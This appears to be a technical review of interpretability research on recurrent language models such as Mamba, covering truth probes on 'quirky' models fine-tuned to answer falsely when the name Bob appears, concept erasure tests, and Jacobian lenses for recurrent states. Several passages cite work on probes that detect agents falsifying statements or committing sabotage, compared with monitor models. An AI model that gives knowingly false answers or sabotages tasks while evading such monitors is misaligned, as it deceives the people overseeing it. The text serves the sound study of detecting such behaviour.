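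The detector has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Paulo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 for BTLM, depending on the kind of probe. Their summary gives 0.82 for linear discriminant analysis on Mamba, but the scores for individual tasks average 0.79. Mallen and colleagues reached 0.90 to 0.95 on the transformers they tested, so BTLM's scores were low for a transformer.

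The gap between Mamba and BTLM depends on where the name stands in the prompt. In the five arithmetic tasks the name follows the equation, while in the other six it precedes the material that the model has to judge. Averaging the appendix scores over all six kinds of probe gives:

| Position of the name | Tasks | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the material | 6 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| After the equation | 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

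Almost all of the shortfall comes from prompts in which the name appears early. State compression could explain this, since Mamba has to carry an early name forward in its recurrent state. But the tasks in the two rows also differ in subject, and difference-in-means shows no such pattern. A better test would use the same questions and change only the position of the name.

It is also unclear whether the detector responds to false answers, since it could get a perfect score by recognising the name Bob. On modular addition, the version based on logistic regression scored 0.97 for Mamba, although the model's output was equally poor with both names. On implication, the same version scored 1.00 for BTLM, whose output was about as accurate with Bob as with Alice. The detector seems to respond to a change in the prompt or in the way the model processes it, whether or not the answer gets worse. Using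 the detector in practice would also require a threshold for raising an alarm. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing one may be difficult, because a detector fitted to easy questions may also treat truthful answers to hard ones as unusual.

### How much the Mamba result can support

In this experiment, Paulo and colleagues tested one moderately sized recurrent model, built from Mamba-1 blocks, and used RWKV only in their other experiments. They also didn't compare their probes with random ones, which would have been a useful control. Mallen and colleagues tried probes with random weights, using Alice's easy questions only to choose each probe's sign, and found that these fairly often separated true from false reasonably well. Without a similar baseline for Mamba, we can't say how far a score of 0.7 exceeds what a random probe could reach by chance.

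Both studies created the errors by fine-tuning, which may make the right answer easier to recover. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so the model could still compute the right answer and change it late, when Bob's name appears. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead, difference-in-means recovered 57% of the gap rather than 68%. Prompt wording also matters. On Mistral 7B, a mixture of at least ten templates cut the share that CCS recovered from 67% to nothing, though most probes trained with labels still performed well. Nobody has published either test on Mamba.

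A model could also be harder to probe if it had no equivalent of Alice. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses some process other than tracking the truth, but gives wrong answers only to questions that people can't check. A probe trained on its checkable answers might learn that process and make the same mistakes. The quirky models avoid this problem because the easy training questions come from a context in which the model tracks the truth.

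All the probes on Mamba read the residual stream, usually at the last token of the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) justifies this position for transformers by noting that attention has gathered information from the entire input there. In Mamba, a right answer that a probe misses in the residual stream may still be in the recurrent state. However, Wagh and Singh found that Mamba-130M's recurrent states point in almost the same direction for different inputs (mean cosine similarity 0.9999), so a probe on the raw state may not find the answer easily.

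### Truth probes on newer models

Recent probes on transformers often score much higher than those on Mamba, but usually on easier tests. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks supplied the true and false answers, so the probes did not have to detect the models' own errors. Each probe was also trained and tested on the same dataset.

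A probe that works on one dataset can do little better than chance on others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. The quirky-model test changes the name and the difficulty but keeps the task the same, so the result on Mamba is weak evidence about whether a probe would work on a new kind of question.

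Negation alone can reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. In the transformer Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a single direction that separated true from false affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated statements the same direction scored 0.079, so it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. Vicidomini also added a full stop to every statement and read the activation there, so that the last token was identical in true and false versions. This avoids a weakness of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's test, where the probe read the answer word itself.

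The 14 transformers Vicidomini tested had at most about 3 billion parameters, which makes them a fairer comparison for Mamba than larger models. On short factual statements, ordinary linear probes scored between 0.64 and 0.90, while the models completed only 26% to 42% of the facts correctly. Probes may work better on larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more consistent as models grow more capable. The result on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba might therefore understate what probes could do on a stronger recurrent model.

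A probe with a high AUROC can also be of limited use when false answers are rare and false alarms are a serious problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of them when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The probes on Mamba, with average AUROCs below 0.8, would probably be of little use as alarms on their own.

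Personas are still difficult for truth probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters whose views contradict the facts, a situation close to Bob's, and reported failures. Other recent methods try to elicit hidden knowledge without a truth probe. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word with methods that included the logit lens. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out. *MechELK* (2026) returns to the quirky-model questions, but only with the transformers Llama 3 and Mistral.

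The recent work closest to recurrent models is *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained falsehood probes on nine models, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families that mix recurrent blocks with attention. After sabotage began, one type of probe on the largest Qwen3.5 flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3 did. The probes were much less stable on small models. Changing the follow-up question used with the probe moved its AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion or more parameters. Because all of these models also use attention, good results on them don't show that a recurrent state alone would support the same probes.

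Since Paulo and colleagues' work, no published study appears to have trained a truth probe on a purely recurrent language model. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* looks for known concepts in Mamba, but does not test whether the model represents a statement as true. There are no published results for errors that a recurrent model makes without special fine-tuning, for transfer between datasets, or for any version of RWKV or xLSTM. Nobody seems to have looked for the right answer in the recurrent state of a quirky model. The arithmetic prompts would be a good place to start, because the equation comes before the name. The state is the same for Alice and Bob until the name appears, so a probe could track it from that point and test whether the right answer remains readable after Bob's name.

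## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A successful probe, like those on the quirky models, does not show whether the model uses the variable that the probe reads. Researchers test this by changing the activations that carry the variable and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

The most detailed test on recurrent models is *Refit the Probe*, which Yuhang Jiang published in June 2026 and had substantially revised by September. Jiang trained four-layer transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTMs and GRUs from scratch, and fine-tuned Mamba-130M and two Pythia models. The usual test deletes only the one direction a probe has found, which leaves the variable in place. Deleting a whole subspace does far more damage in both Mamba and transformers, although the size of the damage is hard to interpret.

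### Tasks with a running answer

Each task has an exact right answer after every token, which the model has to keep up to date as it reads.

| Task | Example input | Right answer after each token | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1, 0, 1, 1 | odd, odd, even, odd | 2 |
| Composing permutations | swap, rotate, swap | BAC, CBA, BCA | 6 |
| Bracket depth | ( [ ] ( | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 11 |

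Parity, as before, is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, three objects start in the order ABC. "Swap" exchanges the first two, and "rotate" moves the last one to the front. The order of the moves matters, since swapping and then rotating gives CBA, while rotating and then swapping gives ACB.

The correct answer in the bracket task is the number of open brackets, up to a limit of ten. It doesn't depend on which brackets are open, so "( [" and "[ (" have the same answer even though different brackets must close them.

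The small models trained on 50,000 40-token sequences per task, and their residual stream has 128 dimensions. Jiang also ran a control like Hewitt and Liang's, shuffling labels between sequences, and the control probes performed at baseline.

### Where the answer becomes readable

The tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so Jiang rescales each probe's accuracy $a$ by the accuracy of guessing, $c$:

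$$\tilde a = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. On parity, for example, an accuracy of 72.7% becomes a score of 0.45. The averages over four training runs are:

| Task | Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
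| Permutations | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On parity, a probe can't read Mamba's answer well until the last block, while the transformer's answer becomes readable more gradually. On brackets, a probe can read the transformer's answer almost perfectly after one block, while Mamba's takes more blocks to become readable.

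The bracket result is more reliable than the parity result, because the transformer's parity score after the third block ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 between training runs. In some runs, the transformer seemed to reach the answer as late as Mamba did. On permutations, the small transformer reached the answer no earlier than Mamba.

The contrast on parity and brackets is clearer in the pretrained models, which have more layers. After fine-tuning, the parity answer became readable in Mamba-130M's late layers and gradually across Pythia-160M's layers. The bracket answer was readable within Pythia's first few layers and later in Mamba. Pythia was also earlier on real Python code, where probes for bracket depth came within one point of their best accuracy 55% of the way through its layers, compared with 83% for Mamba.

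Jiang also probed models of 1.4 billion parameters without fine-tuning. Bracket depth was most readable at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia and at layer 24 of 49 in Mamba (counting the embedding). On parity and permutations, neither model got much above chance, so the results at that size support only the bracket half of the contrast.

Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. An attention head that gives every earlier token equal weight returns this difference divided by the number of tokens read, so one transformer block could plausibly do most of the computation of depth. According to an earlier version of *Refit the Probe*, the four heads in the transformer's first block behave almost identically and average over the preceding text in roughly this way.

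A memory could track parity with one number that changes sign whenever a 1 arrives. Mamba's decay factor lies between 0 and 1, so an old entry can shrink but can't change sign. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2025 result by Grazzi, Siems and colleagues that linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity. Mamba still learned a solution for 40 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 77% at 120 tokens, while the LSTM stayed at 100%.

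This limit can't be the whole explanation, because an LSTM can flip a sign and its parity answer becomes readable just as late. Training rewards only the final output, not making the answer readable earlier. Still, in one of the four GRU runs, the parity answer was perfectly readable after the first block.

A depth profile therefore depends on both the task and the architecture, so Mamba's late representation of parity and transformers' early representation of brackets are not general properties of those architectures. The role of individual components also varies with the task. Small Mamba models built without the short convolution lost 12.6 percentage points of accuracy on permutations and 6.8 on parity, but showed no significant change on brackets.

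What a probe can read also depends on what the model is trained to predict. Jiang trained models on identical bracket sequences to predict either the depth or the type of the innermost open bracket, then probed both groups for the type at positions where bracket counts could not reveal it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After the transformer's third block, the probe was 96% accurate if the model had been trained to predict type and 54% accurate if it had been trained to predict depth. For Mamba, the figures were 80% and 50%.

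The difference did not reproduce at 1.4 billion parameters. A first attempt at that size seemed to show a gap between Pythia and Mamba instead, but that gap disappeared when Jiang compared the models at the same task accuracy.

We can't yet predict a profile from a description of the task. Jiang wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training models on them, and none held for both architectures. The least accurate prediction was that addition with carrying would become readable late. It became readable almost at once. A probe that saw only the current column of digits was already 88% accurate on this task.

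### How transformers track permutations

The reason a profile rises gradually is clearer for transformers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to compose sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. At each layer they trained one probe for the current order of the objects and another for its parity, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce that order.

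The accuracy of the order probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. This fits an "associative" algorithm in which each layer joins neighbouring stretches of moves, so the stretch that one vector summarises doubles from layer to layer. After $\ell$ layers it covers $2^\ell$ moves. In a sequence of $T$ moves, the probe should then be right at about a fraction

$$\frac{2^\ell}{T}$$

of positions. For 100 moves that is 8% after three layers, 32% after five and all of them after seven. If the models had updated the order one move at a time, accuracy would have risen in a straight line. Li and colleagues found no evidence for that.

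Mamba's scores in the table above also nearly double at each block, on both parity and permutations. With only four layers, an exponential rise looks sudden, so the late rise in Mamba's scores might reflect the same kind of pairing. Four points are too few to identify an algorithm, but they are evidence against the simplest account of a recurrent model, in which one layer updates the answer at each token and the layers above pass it on.

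Some of the transformers first worked out the parity of the permutation in their early layers, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then determined the rest by the associative method. A linear probe could read parity early in these models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the others. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two approaches, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned, so architecture and task together don't fully determine a profile.

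To test whether the models used these representations, Li and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. They took two sequences that differed only in the first move, ran the model on one, and replaced its activations at the first $t$ positions of one layer with those from the other. They scored the result by how far the model's preference moved:

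$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

LD is the difference in log-probability between the two sequences' answers. A score of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the clean answer. At deeper layers, only exponentially longer replacements had any effect, because the information about the first move had already travelled to later positions. When probes suggested that a model used the associative algorithm or the parity route, patching always showed the matching pattern.

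Patching inserts activations that the model actually produces, so it avoids some of the side effects of deletion. But it replaces everything at the chosen positions, so it can't isolate one variable. Jiang patched the fine-tuned Mamba-130M after its next-to-last block and recovered 97.5% of the difference on parity and 98.4% on brackets. Only one block was left to run, so the result mostly confirms that the last block doesn't change the answer.

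### Why deleting one direction proves little

A common way to single out a variable is to delete the direction that a probe has found. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

The researcher lets the model continue from $h'$, measures its accuracy, and repeats the test with random directions deleted for comparison. Many readers would take a large drop in accuracy to mean that the model needs the variable, and no drop to mean that it doesn't. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of how vision transformers represent distance in a scene, uses this method and describes the model as relying on the probe's direction at every layer.

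Both interpretations assume that the deletion removed the variable. Jiang checked this by training a new probe on the edited activations. For parity in Mamba's last block, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. For brackets in the transformer's first block, it was 1.000 both times. A probe for $K$ possible answers has up to $K-1$ independent directions, and a new probe could still recover the variable after all of them were deleted together.

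The reason is easiest to see with two coordinates. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to read only the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails and a new one reads the second copy perfectly. What happens to the model depends on which copy it uses:

| Deleted direction | What remains | New probe | Model that reads copy 1 | Model that reads copy 2 |
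|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, y) | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| (0, 1) | (y, 0) | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| (1, 1), scaled to length one | (0, 0) | fails | fails | fails |

In the top two rows, the deletion shows which copy the model reads, but not whether it needs $y$. The result is similar in the small models. On brackets, deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of their accuracy, even though a new probe could read the depth as well as before. The drop shows that these models are sensitive to this one direction.

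The bottom row shows that a single direction can be enough if it is the right one. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activation for "yes" and the average for "no". After the deletion, this difference becomes

$$\delta' = \delta - (w \cdot \delta)\,w$$

which is zero only if $w$ points along $\delta$. A probe trained to classify well usually picks another direction, because it also avoids coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Deleting $\delta$ itself is called mean projection, and it uses the same direction as the difference-in-means probes in the quirky-model experiments. Whichever direction a researcher deletes, training one new probe is a cheap way to check whether the variable has gone.

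A near-zero drop can also come from how researchers scale their data. They often train probes on standardised activations, in which every coordinate has the same spread. To convert the probe's weights back to the original scale, they divide each weight by its coordinate's original spread. If two coordinates have spreads of 10 and 0.1 and the probe gives each a weight of 1, the converted weights are 0.1 and 10. The resulting direction lies almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies, so deleting that direction removes almost none of the variation in the activations.

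In pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction carried on average no more variance than a random direction, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang concludes that the figure is not evidence about what the model uses.

### Subspace erasure

Jiang replaced the single deletion with iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had already combined it with a test of the model's behaviour. The procedure has five steps:

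1. Train a linear probe for the variable on one layer's activations.
2. Delete the direction it found from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than guessing or the budget of directions runs out.
4. Delete all $k$ directions at once inside the running model and measure the accuracy of its answers.
5. Repeat step 4 with random subspaces of the same dimension $k$.

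The random control is necessary because deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain. The score is the share of the accuracy above chance that the model loses:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

The table gives the average loss for the small models at the layer where the answer first becomes fully readable, with the loss from random subspaces in brackets.

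| Model | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% (0.1%) | 96.8% (3.9%) | 93.2% (58.6%) |
| Mamba | 46.4% (0.0%) | 97.4% (1.0%) | 69.9% (30.7%) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% (0.0%) | 98.1% (2.1%) | 85.0% (35.4%) |

Most of these losses are large in both recurrent models and transformers, but they are weaker evidence than they look. On parity and permutations, the readable layer is the last one, and little more than the output layer follows it. The output layer is usually linear, so if erasure prevents every linear probe from reading the answer, that layer can hardly read it either, and a loss close to 100% is almost guaranteed. Such a loss confirms that the erasure worked but shows little about how earlier blocks use the variable.

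On brackets, the models still have blocks to run after the erasure, so the test is more informative. But the erased subspace takes up most of the layer's 128 dimensions, and erasing a random subspace of that size is also very damaging. The two losses differ by 35 percentage points for the transformer, 39 for Mamba and 50 for Mamba-2.

In Mamba, the loss from erasure on parity was 0.46 ± 0.40 over four training runs, so some runs must have lost far more than others. This partial loss needs an explanation if erasure at the last layer should ruin the output almost automatically. One possible explanation is that the output layer may still read parity linearly even when a probe is at chance. Suppose that along some direction, "odd" examples sit at −1 two thirds of the time and at 2 otherwise, while "even" examples sit at 1 and −2 in the same proportions. Both averages are zero, so a probe trained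 in the usual way finds nothing. Yet an output layer that answers "odd" below zero and "even" above it is right two thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank examples informatively after their group averages have become equal. It is unknown whether this happened in Mamba.

In the pretrained models, erasing the subspace removed 0.89 of Mamba's accuracy above chance and 0.71 of Pythia's, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension removed less than 0.03. A loss of 0.89 would take a parity model from 98% accuracy to 55%. The same Mamba had lost almost no accuracy on parity when Jiang deleted only the probe's direction.

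At this scale the erasure was incomplete. It was limited to 256 directions, a third of the residual stream's width, and probes could still partly read the variable after all of them were removed. The losses show that both models depend heavily on the erased subspace, but not that they would fail if only the variable were missing. A 256-dimensional subspace can hold much other information, and random subspaces of the same dimension may carry less of the activations' variance. The gap between 0.89 and 0.71 isn't good evidence of a difference between architectures either, since the erasure may have been more complete in one model than in the other.

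Critics of nullspace projection have raised this problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that the method can fail, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which linear erasure also removed information the task needed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that mean projection and LEACE remove the target more precisely than iterative nullspace projection, which also makes random changes to the activations.

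*LEACE* (2023) calculates the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the variable. The formula is simplest when the labels $z$ are known at the time of the edit:

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

$\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between activations and labels, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the labels' covariance. The edit subtracts the part of the activation that a linear regression on the labels can predict. In the example with two copies of $y$, both coordinates become constant.

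The version of LEACE that works without labels removes at most $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ possible answers. For bracket depth that means at most ten, whereas nullspace projection removed as many as 100 in the small models, so the random control would probably do far less damage. Repeating the bracket test with LEACE would be a good way to measure how much of Mamba's 70% loss comes from losing the depth itself.

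Linear erasure doesn't remove information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Later blocks are nonlinear and might still recover it, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes for nonlinear predictors. They could also recompute the answer from the input tokens, if those remain readable in the residual stream. A model that still performs well after erasure may therefore still depend on the variable. In the small models, at the layers where the answer first became readable, nonlinear probes were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than linear ones, so before erasure they found little that linear probes missed.

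### Probing one tensor and editing another

All of these tests require the probe and the edit to act on the same vector. With Mamba this is easy to get wrong, because of how its standard code stores the residual stream. To save time, the code postpones adding a block's output to the running total until the next block begins, where it can merge the addition with the normalisation. Block $i$ therefore returns two tensors, its own output $m_i$ and the total $r_i$ from before that output. The residual stream after the block is their sum:

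$$h_i = r_i + m_i$$

A researcher who saves only the tensor named "residual" gets $r_i$, which is one block out of date. Jiang measured a relative difference between $r_i$ and $h_i$ of 0.31 in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 at both ends.

Suppose $r_i = (3, 0)$ and $m_i = (0, 4)$, so that $h_i = (3, 4)$, and a probe on $h_i$ finds the direction $(0, 1)$. Deleting this direction from $r_i$ changes nothing, since its second coordinate is already zero. The model carries on with $(3, 4)$, and its accuracy doesn't drop even if it relies entirely on the second coordinate. No error message appears. To make the edit correctly, one first decides what the edited stream $h_i'$ should be and then replaces the block's output with

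$$m_i' = h_i' - r_i$$

For Pythia, the standard library saves the residual stream before each block and adds a final entry after the last normalisation, so that entry is not the raw output of the last block. For Mamba, it saves the stream after each block. Entries with the same number therefore come from different points in the two models.

### How the conclusions changed

This mistake affected the earlier version of *Refit the Probe*. It reported that deleting the probe's direction at layer 7 of Pythia-160M cut bracket accuracy by 81 percentage points, while the same edit cut Mamba-130M's accuracy by less than 5 points at every layer. It concluded that Mamba had no fragile layer and spread its information over many directions. When the probe and the edit use the same tensor, Mamba loses up to 46% of its above-chance accuracy (at layer 19) and Pythia up to 30% (at layer 7). The two versions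 use different scales, but that difference is far too small to explain the reversal. The losses also vary a lot between runs (±20 and ±19), so Mamba's larger loss is weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

The corrected sweep still shows that the layer with the highest probe accuracy need not be the one with the largest loss. On brackets, Mamba's loss fell from 46% at layer 19 to 0.7% at layer 23, the last layer, while probe accuracy rose to 99%. Pythia's loss also peaked at an earlier layer than its probe accuracy. Only the bracket task supports the abstract's claim that the two layers differ in every pretrained model. On parity and permutations, Pythia-160M's loss and probe accuracy both peaked at its last layer, and Mamba's loss was not clearly larger than with random directions at any layer.

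Choosing a single best layer can also distort such comparisons. In the small Mamba trained on brackets, several layers tied for perfect probe accuracy. The chosen layer happened to be the third block in two training runs, where the deletion reduced performance by 12% to 14%, and the fourth block in the other two, where it had no effect. Averaging these results would make the model look unstable.

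Jiang also withdrew a comparison on Python code. In the earlier version, deleting Pythia's main direction of variation at the last layer caused a drop of 59 percentage points, while deleting the probe's direction caused almost none. Jiang took this as evidence that bracket depth occupied a wide subspace. But the probe read the stream after the final normalisation and the edit changed it before the normalisation, so the result compared two different tensors.

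More fundamentally, the earlier version treated a large drop after deleting one direction as evidence that the model needed that direction's information. The revised version argues against this inference. The earlier version's main conclusion was the contrast between depth profiles, which the revised version presents only as the observation that motivated the study.

All of these edits act on the residual stream. Erasing a variable after one block leaves the recurrent states of that block and the blocks below it intact. The losses show that later blocks depend on the stream's contents at that layer, but not where the model keeps the variable from one token to the next. Testing whether Mamba relies on a running answer in its recurrent state would require editing that state directly.

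## Can the recurrent state itself be decoded into words?

Editing a variable in Mamba's recurrent state requires knowing which directions in the state carry it. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (September 2026), Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid look for such directions by translating the states of four Mamba models into words. On most of their tasks, a known intermediate concept ranked higher when decoded from the state than from the residual stream.

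### Why the logit lens does not fit the state

The unembedding cannot be applied directly to a block's recurrent state, because the state is many times longer than the vector the unembedding accepts. Cutting the state down to the right length would not help, because its coordinates have no fixed relation to the vocabulary. All blocks add their outputs to the same residual stream, and the unembedding reads the result, so training encourages those outputs to share coordinates. Only the block itself writes and reads its state, so training does not encourage the state to use the same coordinates.

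Mamba-2 shows how arbitrary the coordinates of a state are. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and replace the state, the write vector and the read vector of one head as follows:

$$S_t' = S_t M^\top, \qquad \bar{B}_t' = M\bar{B}_t, \qquad C_t' = M^{-\top} C_t$$

The update still holds, because the decay is a single number, and the readout is unchanged:

$$S_t' C_t' = S_t M^\top M^{-\top} C_t = S_t C_t$$

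Every number in the state may now be different, yet the block computes exactly the same output, so no particular entry has to correspond to a particular word.

We could let the block read its own state and apply the logit lens to the output, but this would miss anything the block keeps for a later token.

A linear probe can take a vector of this length as input but easily overfits it. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can fit every possible labelling of $d + 1$ points, provided that the points do not all lie on one hyperplane. A probe on the state of one Mamba-2 block could therefore fit 655,361 examples perfectly, even with random labels. Testing on held-out examples would reveal the overfitting, but it would not help find the right direction among the many that fit the training data.

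### The Jacobian lens

A different kind of lens solves the problem of coordinates without using labels. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for transformers. Their paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from the effect of a small change. If we nudge the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the final vectors at that token and later ones also change. For a small nudge, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the change. The lens averages this matrix over tokens and texts:

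$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

It then sends the activation through the average and decodes the result as usual:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The top words are those that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across texts. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across 1,000 prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt reflects both this general tendency and how that text uses a concept.

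If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but training fits that matrix to the model's final predictions, so it can use any correlation that improves the fit. Suppose two coordinates $a$ and $b$ are equal throughout the training text, and the later blocks use only $a$, so the final score is $z = a$. A trained map can predict $z$ equally well from $a$, from $b$ or from their average. The derivative of $z$ is 1 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $b$, so the J-lens gives $b$ zero weight.

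The difference matters most for intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to identify Mars before answering *red*. The J-lens returned *color* in early layers, then *Mars*, then *red* in late layers. The tuned lens returned *red* from 38% of the depth onwards. The logit lens also returned *Mars* and *red*, but gave meaningless fragments before 58% of the depth.

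On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered the steps best and the tuned lens worst. The order was reversed for predicting the next token. Perplexity, which Paulo and colleagues used to compare lenses on recurrent models, would therefore be a poor way to judge a J-lens.

Anthropic also published several outside reviews of the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mostly discuss the paper's comparison with human consciousness. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers raise the main reservation about the lens itself, which is that it depends on the model's vocabulary, an imperfect list of concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token, while "sheepdog" may have none. A concept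 without its own token can be present in an activation and still be hard to read with the lens.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, shares this concern. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda reports replicating the core findings on the transformer Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives. Nanda therefore recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. Wang and Reid avoid part of the problem by looking only for single-token concepts they know in advance.

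### From the residual stream to the state

The derivative in the J-lens does not have to start from the residual stream. Wang and Reid flatten the state $s_{\ell,t}$ of a block into one long vector and differentiate with respect to that. Let $Z$ be the sum of the final residual-stream vectors over the positions they use in a prompt. The full-path state lens is

$$J_\ell^{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

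For Mamba-2 2.7B, this matrix has 2,560 rows and 655,360 columns. It maps a state to a vector in the coordinates of the final residual stream, so the model's own normalisation and unembedding can decode that vector.

A state can affect the rest of the computation by two routes. The block reads it at the current token and adds the result to the residual stream, and the block also carries it forward, so that it contributes to readouts at later tokens. The full-path lens includes both routes. A readout-only lens keeps just the first:

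$$J_\ell^{\text{read}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_{\ell,t}}\, C_{\ell,t}\right]$$

Here $y_{\ell,t}$ is what the block reads from its state before gating and projection. It doesn't affect the block's own future states, though it can still affect other tokens through later blocks.

Wang and Reid calculate the full derivative backwards through the text. If $r_t$ is the effect through the current readout and $g_t$ is the total effect, then

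$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

Suppose the state is a single number that halves at every token, and each readout has an effect of 1. At the last token, the total effect is 1. One token earlier it is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and two tokens earlier $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$. The readout-only effect is 1 at all three tokens. So the full-path lens gives more weight to parts of the state that decay slowly, because they can affect more of the later text.

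Both lenses average over many tokens, each with its own read vector $C_t$. Either lens can therefore reveal content in a particular state that the current $C_t$ doesn't read, as long as other tokens often read it.

Wang and Reid fitted all their lenses on 1,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut each passage to 128 tokens and left out the first 16 positions and the last, so each passage supplied up to 111 positions. They kept the model frozen and used no concept labels. The final block has no state lens, because its output is the target of the derivative. For Mamba-3, whose state also rotates from token to token, they converted each state to the coordinates of the current token before averaging.

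The residual and state lenses both produce vectors in the final coordinates, so we can add the two. Let $r_h$ be the residual-stream vector after its J-lens and $r_s$ the state after its own. The two joint readouts are

$$r_{\text{plain}} = r_h + r_s, \qquad r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_h}{\lVert r_h\rVert} + \frac{r_s}{\lVert r_s\rVert}$$

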